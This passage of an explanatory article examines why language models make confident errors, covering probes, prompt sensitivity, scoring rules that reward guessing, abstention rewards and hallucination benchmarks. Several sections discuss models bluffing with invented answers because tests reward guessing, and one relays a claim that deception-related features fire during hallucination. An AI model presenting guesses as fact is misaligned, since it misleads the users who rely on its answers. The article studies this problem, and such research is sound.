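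Better evidence that training itself matters comes from changing the training objective. DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between the preferred response and the rejected one. When Huang and colleagues capped that gap for Mistral 7B, the model's confident errors fell by up to 35.3% compared with ordinary DPO.

Confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. People are unlikely to have often repeated a particular falsehood about them, so copying from the training text probably explains few of these errors. The single-route claim requires a high probability, which a model can acquire during post-training, after it has finished learning from the original text.

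### When a high probability becomes a warning

Token probabilities are even harder to use as a measure of confidence when a model reasons before answering. A reasoning model has usually stated or implied its answer before it writes the final version. If the reasoning ends with "so the total is 12", the token "12" will have a very high probability in the answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

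Althoubi measured the effect in the two Qwen3 models, with reasoning on and off. A simple program predicted whether an answer was correct by weighting six signals, one of which was the logarithm of the answer's token probability. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher probability counted towards correctness with reasoning off (a weight of +0.129) but towards error with reasoning on (−0.176).

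These weights describe what the probability adds once the program has taken the other five signals into account, including how often repeated answers agreed. A negative weight could mean, for example, that a highly probable answer was a bad sign only when the model's other attempts disagreed with it, so it doesn't show that probable answers were wrong more often overall. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the weight on probability was negative in both modes, at −0.080 with reasoning off and −0.379 with it on.

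The spread of the final answers was a more consistent guide to truth than their token probabilities. Across the eight model settings that Althoubi tested, entropy over repeated answers had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88. The AUROC for entropy over the tokens of a single answer ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 across tests of one model.

Expressions of doubt in the reasoning were informative mainly because they reflected its length. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.81 for the smaller Qwen3 model on one mathematics test. After Althoubi removed the effect of length, the score fell to 0.47, below chance. Longer attempts contained more of these words and were more often wrong.

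Thresholds also did not transfer between models. A program fitted to Gemma 3 had an ECE of 0.343 when applied to Olmo 3, compared with 0.097 for one fitted to Olmo 3. A rule such as "trust answers above 90%" that works for one model may therefore mislead users of another.

### Signals inside the network

Even when a false answer is as probable as a true one, the model's internal values may differ between the two. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion weights in *The Confidence Manifold*. They gave each model TruthfulQA questions, each paired with a true or a false answer, and recorded its internal values at the last token. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate true answers from false ones and tested it on questions left out of its training.

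On four of these models, they compared the probe with methods that use only the output. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60, and the probability of "True" scored 0.44 to 0.64, while the probes scored 0.80 to 0.94. For popular misconceptions, then, the internal values were a much better indicator of whether an answer was true than the output, which revealed little.

The probe learned a very simple rule. Cho and colleagues averaged the internal values separately for true and false answers, then classified each new answer by which average it was closer to. This did about as well as the trained probe once they had reduced the values to a few dimensions. For the smallest model, 25 labelled answers were enough to reach 90% of the score it got with all the data.

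Two further results limit what the probes show. First, their advantage nearly disappeared on ordinary question sets. For Qwen2-7B, the probability of "True" scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on three of these sets, and distance to the averages scored between 0.91 and 0.97. Second, probes trained only on TruthfulQA did badly on those three sets, with average scores between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several sets together raised the scores for most models, to as high as 0.91.

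A probe may therefore learn something narrower than truth. A probe on the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, scored 0.80 on TruthfulQA, although the model is unlikely to know most of the answers. The probe may have picked up typical differences in phrasing between TruthfulQA's true and false answers. Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length as the explanation, and a probe also still worked on reworded answers, but subtler differences in phrasing could survive rewording.

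Changing a model's internal values gives evidence that the signal affects what the model writes. When Cho and colleagues pushed Qwen2-7B's values towards the "true" side while it answered, its error rate on TruthfulQA fell from 56% to 52%. Pushing them the other way raised it to 61%, and random pushes of the same kind had almost no effect. The signal has only a small effect on the answers, since more than half were still wrong even with the strongest push.

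Huang and colleagues also looked inside a model and found no early sign of confident errors. They converted the values at each layer into next-token predictions. For true and false answers alike, the token the model finally chose usually became the top prediction only in the last 15% of the layers. This is compatible with the probe result, because a difference that a probe can learn from labelled examples in the middle layers need not change the top prediction there.

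### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Models sometimes make confident errors even though they give the right answer under a different prompt. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) looked for such errors in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) extended the work to more prompts.

Both papers test knowledge by asking a trivia question six times with a plain prompt that includes three worked examples. One answer comes from greedy decoding and five from sampling at a temperature of 0.5. A question counts as known if all six answers are right. In *HACK*, the base models met this standard on about two thirds of the questions in one set and a third in another. Fewer than 6% of the questions got between one and five right answers.

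The researchers then asked the known questions again with different text before them. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, one version opened with a child asking for help with a school project, and another, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students taking a test. *HACK* added everyday requests and instructions to be truthful. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when given the plain prompt, but named the Arctic fox after the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate".

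In *HACK*, models answered between 3.7% and 13.9% of known questions incorrectly, depending on the prompt and model. To see how many of these errors were confident, Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between that token and the next most probable one, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones, using equal numbers of each. On average, between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions counted as certain, depending on the model, the question set and the measure.

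That range is a share of the errors on questions the model could answer, not of all hallucinations. Errors on questions it couldn't answer were more numerous. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the base Mistral model gave a certain but wrong answer to roughly 0.6% to 4% of known questions.

For the base Mistral model with the child's prompt, Simhi and colleagues counted an answer as "certain" if its first token met a probability threshold of 0.5, so the alternatives could still have nearly half of the probability. About 20% of the base model's errors met this threshold. In the post-trained version, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9, which is closer to what the single-route claim requires and agrees with the other evidence on post-training.

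On one question set, the same questions tended to produce errors made with certainty under different everyday prompts, so these errors were more than noise. Under two different prompts, they overlapped by 13% to 41%, compared with 4% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. Even so, most of the errors made with certainty depended on the prompt.

A test that changed the network's internal values supports the idea that the right answer was available. Simhi and colleagues adjusted these values in a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones, much as Cho and colleagues did. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had failed all six times. Most errors of both kinds remained, so the adjustment is more useful for checking the classification than for correcting errors.

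These errors are a problem for the single-route claim. A false answer can be highly probable and have no likely alternative under one prompt, as the claim says, but the same model gives the right answer six times out of six under another. The most probable answer therefore depends on the whole prompt, including text unrelated to the question, so a fair test of whether a false answer is the only likely one has to vary the prompt as well as the random seed.

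Missing facts can't explain such errors, and shared falsehoods in the training text probably don't explain most of them. Among questions whose answers two models both knew, the sets they got wrong overlapped by only 9% to 16%. Falsehoods that many people had written down should have misled both models more often.

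## Why do models still guess after later training, and how often?

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever its best answer is unlikely to be right. But when Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, all three answered incorrectly and none said "I don't know". ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". These answers differ so much that they are unlikely to come from one false statement in shared training text.

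Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the guessing to how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none.

The proof holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the answers being correct. If a question has a finite list of possible answers and at least one is correct, the chances of each being correct add up to at least 1. At least one answer therefore has a better chance of scoring than "I don't know", which never scores.

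Here, "local optimum" refers to test scores. The result holds however unlikely the guess is to be correct, so under this scoring, guessing one of 365 equally likely birthdays is better than answering "I don't know".

Penalties for errors change the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns

p − L(1 − p)

on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 3, the threshold is 3/4, or 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points, so it's worth giving. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

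| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Average score at 60% | Average score at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Giving credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing, the threshold is again 75%. The best penalty depends on how much an error would harm the user. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift.

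### What popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards as of June 2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. So even on WildBench, "I don't know" could score lower than a partly false answer.

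Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the scoring can affect a model's behaviour even if nobody trains it on the test itself. Two OpenAI models show how misleading accuracy can be. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first as written and then with an added instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess:

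| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini despite making nearly four times as many errors. When GPT-5-mini did answer, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini. When both had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy without the instruction came from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge.

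When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini answered another 61.7% of the questions, but the share it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If it was about as accurate as before on the questions it had already been answering, only about 9% of the extra answers were right. The model could therefore to some extent identify the questions it was likely to get wrong.

The model still answered too often for a cautious user. With a penalty of 1 point per error, its score without the instruction would have been 16.0 − 20.8 = −4.8 points per 100 questions, so it would have done better by always abstaining. But the plain questions didn't state any penalty for errors.

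### Telling a model what an error costs

An "open rubric" states the scoring rule in the question. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. One question asked what years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president.

They wanted to know whether the scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one, and if not, it abstains. The baseline is the average score of the same two answers without the check.

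Each cell below gives the score without the check, then with it. The first two score columns come from questions that didn't mention the scoring, and the last two from questions that did.

| Model | Unstated, L = 0 | Unstated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
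| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no penalty and no stated rule, the score is accuracy, and the check lowered accuracy for every model. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

Subtracting the second column of scores from the first gives the error rates. The check cut GPT-5's errors from 44% of questions to 14% and lowered its accuracy by 7 points. Gemini 3 Pro's errors fell from 28% to 9%, and its accuracy fell by 10 points. Grok 4's errors fell from 47% to 15%, and its accuracy fell by 13 points. Claude Opus 4.5's errors fell from 30% to 20%, and its accuracy fell by 3 points.

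In the errors that remained, the model had judged its two answers consistent. These made up about a third of the original errors for Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and about two thirds for Claude. The judging model may have accepted some pairs that differed or rejected some that agreed, so these fractions only roughly estimate how often a false answer was repeated. They suggest that for most false answers in three of the four models, other answers or abstention also had a substantial probability.

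Kalai and colleagues emphasise that the check helped in every case once the question stated the scoring. The table shows that it also helped all four models when errors carried a penalty of 1 that the question didn't mention. At that level, penalising errors was enough to make the check worthwhile, whether or not the question stated the penalty.

Stating the rule also lets one model adapt its answers to different stakes. Even without the check, telling the models about the penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to guess. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose.

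The models still didn't abstain enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though it had been told to answer only when it was more than 75% confident.

The comparison at zero penalty isn't quite a fair test of accuracy as a measure. For questions with an instruction never to abstain, the researchers replaced the check with a prompt to pick the better of the model's two answers. This raised accuracy by one or two points, but it is a different procedure from the one that lowered accuracy in the first column. A developer could also use it on ordinary questions, without stating any rule.

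Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the more practical limitation that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A model could learn to behave well when the prompt states a penalty and still guess when someone asks a question without one. They therefore see some value in tests that don't state the rule and instead score answers by the harm an error would do in that context, although such harm is hard to assess. Their three categories (correct, wrong and no answer) also don't cover a reply such as "I would guess 1998, but I'm not sure."

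### Rewarding abstention in training

Developers can use the same scoring as a reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and knows its chances on each. It has a 90% chance of answering 40 of them correctly, a 60% chance on 30 others, and a 10% chance on the last 30. The best policy under each penalty gives these average results:

| Penalty for an error | Questions answered | Correct | Wrong |
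| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 57 | 43 |
| 1 | 70 | 54 | 16 |
| 3 | 40 | 36 | 4 |

A penalty of 1 removes 27 errors and only three correct answers. Raising it to 3 removes 12 more errors but also another 18 correct answers. As the threshold rises, the model loses more correct answers for each error it avoids, because the additional answers it withholds are more likely to be right. A real model estimates its chances of being right only roughly, so it would lose more correct answers for the same reduction in errors.

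A large penalty for wrong answers can also hinder learning during training. A model that abstains on all hard questions gets no reward for learning to answer them. If it starts doing this early, it may never produce the correct answers that would show it could do better.

Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero for a wrong answer is consistent with that order, so the guidelines don't settle how large the penalty should be. The confidence threshold for answering could be 1% or 99%.

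Another option is to reward honest statements of confidence. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the confidence the model states. A suitable reward is

y − (q − y)².

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence q equals p. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it claims to be certain. Since p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving its most probable answer, so in principle it can learn to report its uncertainty without losing accuracy.

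This reward doesn't eliminate false answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could give a wrong birthday every time, state 0% confidence every time, and have no calibration error. The answer wouldn't be a hallucination in the usual sense, because the model wouldn't be presenting the date as fact, but some users would ignore the percentage and accept the date.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* proposes making wrong answers vary more, but this doesn't avoid the trade-off either. A program that withheld answers when they varied too much would still need a threshold, and would still withhold some correct answers.

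Rewards also depend on the grader. Kalai and colleagues report that language models used as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. A penalty for errors can't discourage a false answer that the grader accepts.

### Is a guess a bluff?

The incentives explain why guessing is rewarded, but not what happens inside a model when it guesses. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Alexander compares models to students in an exam. As a schoolboy, he guessed on multiple-choice questions but never wrote "John Smith" when he didn't know who had negotiated a treaty, although the name had perhaps a 1-in-10,000 chance of being right. He also never invented whole essays with made-up sources. He says that embarrassment stopped him and that "AIs have no shame."

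He thinks the more interesting question is why models ever stop guessing, and he answers that developers reduce the habit during post-training. GPT-5-mini fits this account well, since it withheld most of its weak answers unless the prompt asked for guesses.

The exam analogy is less accurate for pretraining. Alexander writes that training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish incorrect ones. That is true of a test scored by accuracy, but the loss in next-word prediction does penalize misplaced confidence. A model's habit of confidently picking one answer must therefore come from something other than that loss.

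Alexander also says that models know they are guessing, because researchers have seen deception-related features activate while a model hallucinates. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a signal can accompany false answers without representing an intention to deceive, and the probes described in the previous section detected something narrower than truth. Some errors also aren't best guesses. Simhi and colleagues, for example, found errors on questions the model could already answer.

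*Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, explains fabricated court cases differently. It argues that training on text prediction reinforces a made-up case in the correct format more strongly than an admission of ignorance, because the made-up case more closely resembles a real legal brief. Briefs cite real cases, and no lawyer would write in a brief that they don't know the relevant law.

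This would happen even if the user asked the model to admit when it doesn't know a case. If the model continues the text as a knowledgeable lawyer would write it, "I don't know" is never the natural next sentence.

The site concludes that hallucinations show both a limitation and a misalignment. They are a limitation because long projects, such as building a moon rocket, need very low error rates. They show misalignment because the model has learned to write text that sounds like a lawyer's, while the user wanted a brief that would stand up in court. A footnote adds that the model needn't have a motive to imitate lawyers. It could have several motives that happen to produce imitation, or internal machinery that "motive" doesn't describe well.

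Later measurements count against one part of this argument, the site's mid-2025 claim that training for user satisfaction doesn't fix hallucinations in practice. Newer models have shown large reductions. Instructions also have some effect, since stating a penalty of 1 raised the scores of all four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. But the models still answered below the 75% and 90% thresholds, so the instruction didn't fully control what they did.

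Either a limitation or a misalignment could explain that failure. A model might have wrongly estimated that its answer had an 85% chance of being right, in which case it applied the rule to a bad estimate. Or it might have estimated 40% and answered anyway. Comparing the model's internal confidence with the stated threshold on each question would help separate these cases, which the average scores can't do.

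### Why an accurate model can have a high hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026. It measures both knowledge and willingness to abstain, with questions on business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. Its net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and doesn't penalise refusals, so a model with as many wrong answers as correct ones gets 0. This is the scoring described above with L = 1.

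Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This formula leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly. The rate is therefore the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining, not the share of all its answers that are false. A model that gets 90 out of 100 questions right and the other ten wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that gets ten right, gets 45 wrong and declines 45 has a rate of 50%, although it gives 4.5 times as many false answers.

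Current models show the same effect less dramatically. In results that Artificial Analysis published in autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The other figures in this table follow from those scores and are approximate:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
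| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong answers | 5% | 22% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all complete answers | 7% | 24% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly (the hallucination rate) | 11% | 69% |

For the same set of answers, 22%, 24% and 69% are all accurate error rates for Fable 5.1. Which model is preferable depends on the penalty for errors. Fable 5.1 scores higher if there is no penalty, and Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher once the penalty for an error exceeds about half the credit for a correct answer.

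Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, which is an impressive result for abstention. But the rate needs to be read together with accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

An earlier comparison shows that accuracy and hallucination can rise together. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 1 September that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions in the version of the test then in use. Its accuracy was 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As shares of all questions, correct and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the net score did not change.

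By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, and that its accuracy had risen modestly. A new model can abstain more without being less accurate than its predecessor, because it may also know more. GPT-6 Astra would still have been somewhat more accurate if it had guessed on every question it declined.

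OpenAI's own figures for the same model are very different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the September launch announcement. The first copy listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy from later that day listed 2% and 9.4%, and OpenAI kept changing the figure after that. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance.

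OpenAI's 2% and Artificial Analysis's 51% come from different tests, so the gap doesn't show that either is wrong. Both found that Astra hallucinated less than its predecessor, but the fall was nearly four fifths on OpenAI's revised numbers and a little under half on Artificial Analysis's.

Scores have improved quickly since the test began. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, the leading models scored slightly above 0. Claude models then had the lowest hallucination rates, while xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. A year later, the top score was 54. That score comes from a revised set of questions, but the revision lowered most models' scores because it removed questions that had become too easy.

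Models also seem unlikely to have done well by memorising the public questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and the average difference was only 0.2 points.

A prominent leaderboard now also penalizes errors. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in the company's main index. Kalai and colleagues had argued that separate hallucination tests would have little influence as long as headline scores rewarded guessing. Developers who want a high place in this index now have a reason to teach their models to abstain, although the other eight tests also affect their rank.

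### Does web search solve the problem?

Letting a model look up answers reduces guessing on simple questions. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 answered 49% of the SimpleQA questions correctly with default settings. With extended reasoning and web search, it reached 95.1%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. About 3% of the test's questions may contain errors, so there is little room to improve.

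The benchmark in that headline is HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues published in February 2026. It consists of the three-turn conversations with required citations described earlier. The conversations start from 950 opening questions, and another model writes the follow-ups. A judging program retrieves the cited sources, including full PDFs, to check them.

A model required to give citations is expected to supply a reference whether or not it has learned a suitable one. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. The rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking was 53.8% without search and 38.2% with it.

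The judging program checks for two kinds of failure. The cited source may not exist, or it may exist but not support the claim. On the research questions, web search nearly eliminated invented sources but left many unsupported claims:

| Failure, research questions | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source doesn't exist or is wrong | 38.6% | 7% | 6.4% |
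| Source doesn't support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% | 51.6% |

A model with a search tool can copy a real title and address from its results, so it no longer has to produce a reference from memory. It still has to describe the source's findings, and it may add details that the source doesn't contain. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but made up part of what it attributed to the paper.

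Not all of these failures are false statements about the world, since a true claim with the wrong citation also fails the test. The single-route claim explains little about failures that occur when the source is in the model's input, as with the company summary that contradicted its article.

Without search, larger models generally did better. Within the GPT-5 family, the rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5. Reasoning helped some models but led to longer answers with more claims, each of which could be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one.

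In a smaller experiment in the same study, the researchers asked models 350 short questions, some about things that don't exist and others about real but obscure things, such as rarely cited papers and artworks in local galleries. Models abstained more often on the invented things and hallucinated more often on the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a few scattered mentions in the training text are enough to make a model respond but not to make it respond correctly.

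If that explanation is right, whether a model answers depends partly on how familiar the subject is to it. Familiarity is a poor guide to whether the model can state a particular fact correctly. Someone can recognise a painter's name without knowing when a minor work was finished, and a model in the same position may guess the date.

HalluHard's figures can't be compared with those from AA-Omniscience. HalluHard tests models in multi-turn conversations, requires them to cite sources, and counts unsupported claims as hallucinations, while AA-Omniscience compares each answer with a known correct one. A long reply in HalluHard can contain both supported and unsupported claims. The reported HalluHard results also cover Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models had replaced by autumn 2026. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% on AA-Omniscience and Claude Opus 4.5's 30% on HalluHard therefore come from different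 models as well as different tests.

### The same questions every day

Percentages from these benchmarks are little help in predicting what a person will see when asking a chatbot about, for example, voter ID. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested this more directly for its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as support for asylum seekers, and staff manually assessed the replies to 22 of them.

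Full Fact judged the answers on five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on questions that matter for democracy. An answer can therefore lose marks for a missing source, for example, even if it contains no false statements.

Many answers were accurate and reliable. None of the models repeated the central misinformation behind some of the more sensitive civic questions, where models would be most likely to copy from human writing. Twenty-two questions are too few to show that current models have stopped imitating popular misconceptions, but the result differs sharply from GPT-3's answers about cracked knuckles and broken mirrors.

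Chatbots more often presented old information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Such errors usually have a source, like the old height of the Australian mountain. Several models also gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Those answers were true for one part of the UK but false when applied to all four.

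Full Fact also found a few clear failures of consistency, including a model that stopped giving any coherent answer to one question. Daily testing can catch such changes but can't easily explain them. If an answer changes between Sunday and Monday, the cause could be random sampling, new search results or an update to the model. Only random sampling would show that the model's probability was already split between the two answers on Sunday.
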